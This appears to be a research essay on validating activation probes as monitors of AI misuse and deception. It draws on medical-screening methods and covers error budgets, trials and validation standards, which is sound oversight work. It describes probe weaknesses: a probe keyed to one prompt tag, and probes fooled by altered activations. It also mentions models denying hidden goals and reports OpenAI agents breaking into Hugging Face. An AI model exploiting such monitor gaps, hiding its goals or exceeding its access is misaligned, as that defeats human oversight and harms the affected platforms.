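A head-to-head comparison shows which monitor to keep if an operator can have only one. Most operators could run both, so it is more useful to measure how much adding the probe improves detection. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim that measures probes this way. The gain depends mainly on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes.

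Suppose both monitors' scores follow bell curves with an effect size of d = 3, which means an AUROC of 0.983, and the operator averages the two scores. The difference between the group averages stays at d, but some of the random variation cancels out. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2, so the combined effect size is

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

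| Correlation between scores | Combined AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.987 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 65% |
| 0 | 0.999 | 88% |

A weaker probe can be the better addition if its scores are less correlated with the text monitor's, so choosing the probe with the highest AUROC may be a mistake. For example, a well-weighted combination of the text monitor and an uncorrelated probe with an AUROC of only 0.92 would catch 70% of bad cases. That is more than the operator would catch by adding a probe that was as accurate as the text monitor but had a correlation of 0.5 with it.

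Operators may prefer to keep the scores separate and raise an alarm when either monitor fires. If the text monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, then in the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 bad ones, it catches 80 bad transcripts and raises 1,000 false alarms. A probe with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the text monitor's, would catch 16 of the remaining 20 and add 999 false alarms. Only 1.6% of these extra alarms would be true, compared with 7.4% of the text monitor's, because the text monitor has already caught most of the bad transcripts.

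The operator could instead have spent the extra reviewing time on the text monitor. On the bell-curve model, lowering its threshold until it added as many false alarms as the independent probe would catch five more bad transcripts, so the probe is a much better use of reviewers' time. But a probe that caught only 2 of the 20 and shared half its false alarms with the text monitor would add 500 false alarms for two catches, whereas lowering the text monitor's threshold to add 500 false alarms would catch about three. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 5 hours on each extra catch with the independent probe and 21 hours with the overlapping one.

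To find out whether the probe adds to the text monitor, the operator has to run the probe on confirmed bad transcripts that the text monitor missed. Sensitivity on all bad transcripts could be high only because the probe detects the ones the text monitor already catches.

### When the gain is lower cost

A probe can be worth using even if it detects nothing new. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system, for example, adding the probe mainly helped by cutting the safeguards' extra computation to about an eighth of what it had been.

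Li and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on stored data. When their probe sent the most suspicious 35% of items to the judges, the combined ranking kept 99% of the judges' AUROC. In a separate timing test, running the prompt through the model took about 1.2% as long as generating an answer and judging it. The two tests used different judges, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much time the arrangement would save. The researchers also picked the 35% after seeing the results and didn't measure how many unsafe cases the probe failed to send on, so the arrangement may be less sensitive than judging every item.

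### Cases that the text can't settle

A probe can add the most where the text doesn't contain the answer, as with the models that deny a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also imagined an operator with only Chinese models as text monitors, and tested probes on Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

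But the Anthropic model labelled the answers by judging their text. An operator with that judge could classify the answers from the text alone, so the probe's added value depended on the information available to the operator's text monitor. The researchers also kept only answers that the judge rated clearly false or clearly truthful, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

In another test, researchers checked which answer a model consistently gave to a multiple-choice question, then added a misleading hint that made it switch. Once they removed the model's reasoning, nothing in the transcript showed whether the new answer was sincere. Probes did very well on most of the larger models, but so did asking the model and comparing the probabilities of its replies, as in the hidden-goal test. Asking the model needs no training, so it should be one of the checks a probe has to improve on.

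Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of past comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. They cite an experiment in which tools that read a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit other models.

### A randomised trial of probe alarms

To learn whether a probe prevents harm, an operator could borrow the design of NHS-Galleri. All existing checks would stay on for everyone, and chance would decide whose probe alarms reach reviewers. It could work like this:

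1. Randomise accounts instead of transcripts, because suspending an account changes everything that would have come from it later. For a company's own agents, the unit could be a project.
2. Run the probe on both groups but show its alarms for only one. NHS-Galleri similarly drew blood from everyone and tested half the samples.
3. Give each group its own reviewers and the same number of hours. In the control group, reviewers use the extra time on additional alarms from the text monitor. Otherwise, the trial might show only that more reviewing finds more problems.
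4. Don't tell reviewers which monitor raised an alarm, and don't tell the people who confirm incidents which group an account belongs to.

The main outcome should be confirmed incidents in which harm occurred, such as a completed attack or sabotaged code that reached users. Counting all confirmed misuse would be misleading because the group with an extra monitor will find more of it, just as the Galleri group had more diagnosed cancers. Counting attempted and completed attacks together would have the same weakness as combining cancer stages, because stopping an attack partway would not change the total. Evaluators should also search for incidents in the same way in both groups, for example through random audits and outside reports.

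Reviewer hours should include the time taken from other work, as the diagnostic delays around NHS-Galleri suggest. For wrongly flagged users, the operator can count interrupted sessions, suspended accounts and successful appeals, and measure how long it took to restore access. It should also count how many harmless conversations people read, because this reduces users' privacy even if they never find out.

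The first weeks of such a trial could be unrepresentative because the probe may flag accounts that have already been misusing the service for months. Similarly, the first round of Galleri tests found cancers that had been there for some time, and the researchers reported that round separately. The operator should do the same with the first weeks of the trial.

The trial has to be large because incidents that get past existing checks are rare. In the example with independent errors, about 15 bad transcripts per million would get past the text monitor at its lower threshold, and 4 would get past both monitors. Even if every catch prevented harm, a trial would need a little over a million transcripts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the figures were 15 and 12, it would need about 24 million. Finding the incidents among that many transcripts would be difficult,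 even though scoring them is easy.

A smaller design randomises only the accounts that the probe flags and the text monitor doesn't. Reviewers read half of these alarms immediately and the rest a month later. Nothing differs between the groups until the probe fires, so the operator can ignore all other traffic. The example would produce about 1,015 such alarms per million transcripts, 16 of them true. If harm follows in 90% of the bad cases when review is late but 50% when it is immediate, about 20 bad cases per group would be enough to detect the difference. Finding them would mean labelling roughly 2,500 alarms from 2.5 million transcripts. However, this design doesn't compare the probe with other uses of the same reviewing time, and it can't show how users adapt once they learn about the monitor.

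Delaying review would be hard to justify for an alarm about a biological weapon. The operator could send the most serious alarms to reviewers immediately in both groups, but the trial would then not show whether the probe helps in those cases.

Trials can also take too long. Rosenfeld estimates that a cancer-screening trial with deaths as its outcome would take nearly two decades, by which time the test would probably be obsolete. AI companies replace models far more often than that, and a probe trained on one model may not work on the next. A trial that runs across several model versions would have to test a fixed procedure for retraining the probe and resetting its threshold, so its result would apply more to that procedure than to any one probe.

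## What should a validation standard require?

Most monitors will never go through a randomised trial, so operators need rules about which uses of a monitor weaker evidence can justify. Researchers proposed several sets of rules in 2026. Most of these focus on whether a probe responds to the right thing, with less detail on how many false alarms it may raise.

### Eleven gates and no limit on false alarms

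Li and colleagues propose eleven tests, which they call gates. A probe has to pass the first eight before anyone claims that it predicts behaviour. The last two apply to claims about what causes the behaviour.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data | Examples show the intended behaviour, and at least 85% of the positive ones are distinct |
| Layer | The chosen layer lies 25% to 80% of the way through the model |
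| Shortcuts | Rewording the text lowers the AUROC by less than 0.15 |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training |
| Length | Matching examples by length changes the AUROC by at most 0.05 |
| Natural text | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real conversations |
| Input only | The probe beats a classifier that sees only the model's input by at least 0.10 |
| Shuffled labels | Training on shuffled labels gives an AUROC within 0.05 of chance |
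| Obfuscation | Researchers report the drop under attack, with no pass mark |
| Triangulation | Three ways of measuring the probe direction's effect on behaviour agree |
| Specificity | Removing the direction leaves the model's other abilities intact |

Li and colleagues' own probes passed five of the first eight gates and partly met the other three. The list covers shortcuts and transfer well, but no gate sets a decision threshold or a false positive rate. On the bell-curve model, a probe that just passes the natural-text gate, with an AUROC of 0.70, would catch about 6% of bad transcripts at a 1% false positive rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gates' cutoffs are practical choices.

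The obfuscation gate is also hard to interpret. When the researchers altered activations directly to fool the probe, its AUROC fell almost to zero in all ten cases tested. Users can change only the text, so this worst-case result is weak evidence about how easily a reworded request would get past the probe.

### Testing the decision instead of the score

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compares monitors by the decisions that follow from their scores. In one task, an assistant receives requests to read, change or delete files, and half the requests exceed the user's permissions. The system blocks the 10% of requests with the highest scores and sends the next 10% to a person. It can't stop every forbidden request, so it matters how the monitor ranks the requests.

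A probe with a perfect AUROC of 1.000 had an average loss of 3.33, compared with 5.01 for allowing every request. Multiplying the probe's score by the seriousness of the request lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but cut the loss to 2.16, because forbidden deletions now ranked above forbidden reads. In a comparison added after the first results, the model's own output probabilities, weighted the same way, reduced the loss to 1.74, which is almost the best possible, so the probe was unnecessary.

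Erramilli recommends four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps:

1. See whether the model's output probabilities already give the answer.
2. Train a classifier on the input text with the same labels, and see whether it does as well.
3. Read the activations without asking the model for a verdict, and see whether the signal is still there.
4. Test the scores at the attack rate, review budget and costs that the monitor will face.

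The fourth check made a large difference in a test on programs with hidden backdoors. When half the programs had backdoors and reviewers could audit 2% of them, two probes and a text classifier all filled the audit queue with real backdoors. When only 1% had backdoors, the better probe missed an average of 2.65 of about 15, and the text classifier missed 9.05. That probe read activations without a prior request for a verdict. On a newer Qwen model, the probe that read them after such a request did better, so the better place to read activations differed between the models.

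*ObserverBench* has no pass marks, and its attackers don't adapt to the monitor. Its tasks come with reliable labels, which operators usually lack. Gao comes closest to a standard for alarms. He separates three levels of claim about a monitor. The lowest is that the activations contain the information. The next is that the probe adds to what a good reader of the same text can predict. The highest requires a threshold fixed on separate data, enough bad cases, and acceptable error rates in the unit that the operator acts on. Gao also required a sensitivity of at least 80%. None of his four monitors reached the highest level.

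### Does a detector need a causal account?

*Probing is not enough* proposes an audit called SIEVE, which adds causal tests. Researchers "steer" the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations and check whether the behaviour increases. They also remove the direction and check whether the behaviour declines. Steering must have a larger effect than adding a random direction, an unrelated one, or the same direction at the wrong layer. If evidence is missing, the probe gets a weaker verdict. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe received "insufficient_protocol" because they had published no steering results.

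The proposal grew out of work on a probe meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.50 when the researcher deleted one tag from the prompt. Deleting a random passage of the same length left it at 0.88, so the probe had evidently learned to detect the tag. Steering had no more effect than steering in a random direction, but this was inconclusive because the behaviour hardly ever occurred. The researcher found the flaw by editing the text, which requires no causal theory of the model.

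We have good reason to distrust a probe that lacks causal evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target, that later layers may never use the information it reads, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise. In experiments on true and deceptive statements, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that altering some features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

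For an alarm, though, reliable prediction is enough, even if it relies on information that the model never uses. Similarly, PSA can help doctors find prostate cancer even though it doesn't cause the cancer. Correlated features and noise matter because they make a probe fail on new data, and transfer tests can reveal that failure directly.

A compulsory causal test would also reject useful monitors. All four model families failed Li and colleagues' triangulation gate, including the Llama model, for which a probe predicted unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.983. SIEVE's positive control, a direction known to control refusals, did not receive SIEVE's top verdict. Removing the direction cut refusals from 79% to 47%, but subtracting it had barely more effect than subtracting an unrelated direction. A standard should therefore require causal evidence only when someone makes a causal claim, such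 as "this is the model's representation of lying", or plans to change behaviour by editing activations.

### What the medical checklists add

Medical researchers have separate tools for reporting a study and for judging its risk of bias. STARD 2015 is a 30-item reporting checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, and STARD-AI extended it to AI tests in 2025. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge whether the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, or the flow of patients through a study could have biased the results.

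| Item | Medical tool | Equivalent for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and role of the test | STARD | State what follows an alarm and which check the monitor replaces or supplements |
| Threshold fixed in advance | STARD, QUADAS-2 | Give the date and data used to set it |
| No separate recruitment of sick and healthy people | QUADAS-2 | Sample from one stream of traffic |
| Same reference standard for everyone, without sight of the test result | QUADAS-2 | Label flagged and unflagged transcripts by the same rule, with scores hidden |
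| Missing and indeterminate results | STARD | Count unscored and undecided transcripts |
| Origin and make-up of the datasets | STARD-AI | Say who or what wrote the examples |
| Calibration and model updating | TRIPOD+AI | Report whether scores match real probabilities, and retest after changes |

The items about the reference standard fill the largest gap in the AI proposals. SIEVE and the eleven gates both check whether judge models agree, but judges can agree and still be wrong. A low agreement statistic can also mislead. In the SIEVE example, two judges agreed about 99% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because almost every case belonged to one class.

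A validation standard should also require good records. Li and colleagues withdrew figures on human agreement because they could no longer find the completed label sheets. They also found that they had interpreted one judge's scores in reverse, which had inflated their probe's lead from 0.030 to 0.818 AUROC.

A study can follow every item on a reporting checklist and still describe a poor monitor. The checklists also don't cover how to adjust a result for a different base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) proposes a suitable rule, which is to measure or calculate the predictive value for the cases the detector will process and never copy it from a dataset with a different base rate.

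### Official requirements

As of December 2026, no official AI standard or code of practice appears to set a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false positive rate for internal monitors. The most detailed official document on the safety of advanced models is probably the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as voluntary and a minimum standard of practice. Developers can show that they comply with the underlying law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

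NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers general advice on making evaluations valid and reproducible.

Incident reporting laws don't fill the gap either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out that when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the incident did not have to be reported under California's SB 53. That law covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Companies sometimes publish accuracy figures voluntarily. According to *Probing is not enough*, OpenAI reported that the whole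 safeguard system for GPT-5.6, which includes probes, had a sensitivity of 94.8% for biology and 81.6% for cybersecurity.

Independent testers might not need full access to a model. When Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four large models, access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial. Access to more layers mattered much less, and didn't always help detect unfamiliar kinds of lies.

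### A protocol for a misuse probe

Suppose a coding assistant handles a million conversations a month, of which about 100 contain requests for working malware. The operator wants a probe to pick out conversations for a person to read within a day. The limits below are invented. Another operator could reasonably choose different ones, but should choose them before seeing the results.

1. Write down the intended use. Reviewers have 90 hours a month and need five minutes per alarm, so they can read 1,080. If 80 alarms are true, 1,000 can be false, which allows a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation. The operator also wants a sensitivity of at least 70%. If nobody has time to read the alarms, the project stops here.
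2. Settle the reference standard. Two security experts label the same 200 conversations, half of them suspicious, using a written rule and without seeing scores. Of the conversations that either expert labels bad, both must label at least 80% bad. If they don't, the operator rewrites the rule and tries again with 200 new conversations. After a second failure, the operator narrows the definition of misuse.
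3. Fix the threshold. The operator scores 10,000 harmless conversations from different users and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The monitor then has to catch at least 78 of 100 known attacks that played no part in training. If it fails, the next version needs 100 new attacks.
4. Test transfer. The operator collects attacks from five new sources, including one with very long files, and the monitor has to catch at least 50 of 100 from each. It may flag at most 4 of 500 legitimate conversations about security. After a failure, the operator either excludes that kind of traffic from the intended use or retrains the probe and finds new test data.
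5. Run the monitor in shadow for a month without changing the model. The operator stops early if any week brings more than 300 alarms, or if the first 200 contain no true case. To pass, at least one alarm in 24 has to be true, which means two hours of reading per catch. Reviewers also read 10,000 random unflagged conversations, and two confirmed misses mean failure.
6. Protect the review budget. If a week in service brings more than 300 alarms, the operator repeats step 3 instead of asking reviewers to read faster. Each month, reviewers also receive 20 planted attacks among the alarms and have to recognise at least 18.
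7. Let the approval expire. It ends when the model, its standing instructions or the prompt format changes, and after six months in any case. Renewal means repeating steps 3 and 4 on the new model, followed by a week in shadow.

Gao's method sets the threshold in step 3 at the lowest value that gives 95% confidence of staying within the permitted false positive rate. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, and with 30,000 it is the 21st-highest. Extra harmless data therefore allows a lower threshold and usually a higher sensitivity. But 10,000 conversations from this service would probably include a bad one, which could have one of the top scores and push the threshold up. Experts should check the highest-scoring conversations, mixed with lower-scoring ones, and remove any bad ones.

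Catching 78 of 100 attacks gives 95% confidence that sensitivity to attacks like these exceeds 70%. Flagging no more than 4 of 500 security conversations gives the same confidence that the monitor flags fewer than 2% of such conversations. If they make up 1% of traffic, they would use up at most a fifth of the permitted false alarms.

The shadow run provides weaker evidence about missed cases. A monitor that misses 30 of the month's 100 bad conversations would fail the audit in step 5 only about 4% of the time. If there were more bad conversations than that and it missed 200, it would still pass about 40% of the time. The operator can therefore claim 70% sensitivity on known attacks, but not on all misuse in the service.

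### Different uses need different evidence

The same probe could meet the requirements for one use and be far from meeting those for another.

| Use | Example of a minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Sorting cases for human review | One alarm in 24 is true, and reviewers can read them all |
| Blocking a user automatically | Nine alarms in ten are true |
| Comparing model versions | A modest average difference, measured on the same scale for both versions |
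| Supporting a claim that a model is honest | At least 95% sensitivity for every relevant kind of lie |

In the running example, blocking required a false positive rate of about one in 95,000. To establish that rate, an operator would have to test the monitor on about 285,000 independent harmless conversations and get no false alarms. Most operators would do better to require a second check before blocking and measure the error rate of the two together.

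Comparing versions requires much less of the probe, because random errors on single transcripts largely average out. Take a probe with an effect size of d = 0.8, far too weak for sorting single cases. Suppose one version of an agent includes a knowing falsehood in 10% of its reports and the next version does so in 5%. The average scores then differ by

(0.10 − 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.04 standard deviations.

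With about 10,000 reports from each version, the operator would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Scoring that many is cheap.

However, a model update can easily shift honest scores by more than 0.04 standard deviations. The operator can avoid this by having one unchanged model read the reports from both versions and running the probe on that model's activations. A change in writing style could still shift the scores, so the operator should follow up the result with a manual check. Labelling about 430 reports per version would detect the same difference without a probe. The probe is more useful when the operator wants to compare many versions or tasks and has labels for only a few.

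Supporting a claim of honesty is the hardest use, because it relies on the absence of alarms. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had a median sensitivity of 40% at a 2% false positive rate. If such a probe raises no alarm, the chance that the model is lying falls only to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 6.4%.

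With 95% sensitivity it would fall to 0.6%. Asking more questions helps only if the probe's misses are independent, and they aren't if the probe can't detect a certain kind of lie. To show 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a probe has to catch 59 out of 59 confirmed lies of each kind. Researchers don't have that many confirmed natural cases of strategic deception, so an internal monitor can't currently support this claim by itself.

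### When full validation is too slow

One objection is that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished validating its monitor. The protocol above takes at least a month. Its shadow run requires about 257 hours of reading at one minute per unflagged conversation, or six to seven weeks of full-time work for one person.

Much of that work carries over to the next model, though. The labelling rule, stored conversations and known attacks remain usable, so the operator can repeat steps 3 and 4 within days if the old probe still works or retraining it is quick. Reviewers also read the alarms during the shadow run and can report anything dangerous they find, so the monitor can provide some protection during the month of testing.

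For the period before validation is complete, the operator can limit both what the monitor does and what anyone claims for it:

| Evidence so far | Permitted claim | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 | It detects known attacks at a fixed threshold | Record alarms for testing |
| Step 4 | It also works on the new sources tested | Send alarms to reviewers for up to 60 days |
| Steps 5 and 6 | It produces a known number of true and false alarms in this service | Routine review |
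| Randomised trial | It reduces harm | Count that reduction in decisions about other safeguards |

Staged claims work only if the operator accepts an unwelcome result. Gao had decided in advance that one of his tests needed at least 40 bad cases. When the test produced only 38, he recorded the evidence as insufficient instead of adding two more.

Provisional use could easily become permanent, since switching off a monitor that might be catching attacks is hard to justify. A better rule would end the permission after 60 days without requiring the operator to turn the monitor off. Reviewers could still read its alarms, but the operator could no longer cite it as a working safeguard or as a reason to relax another check.
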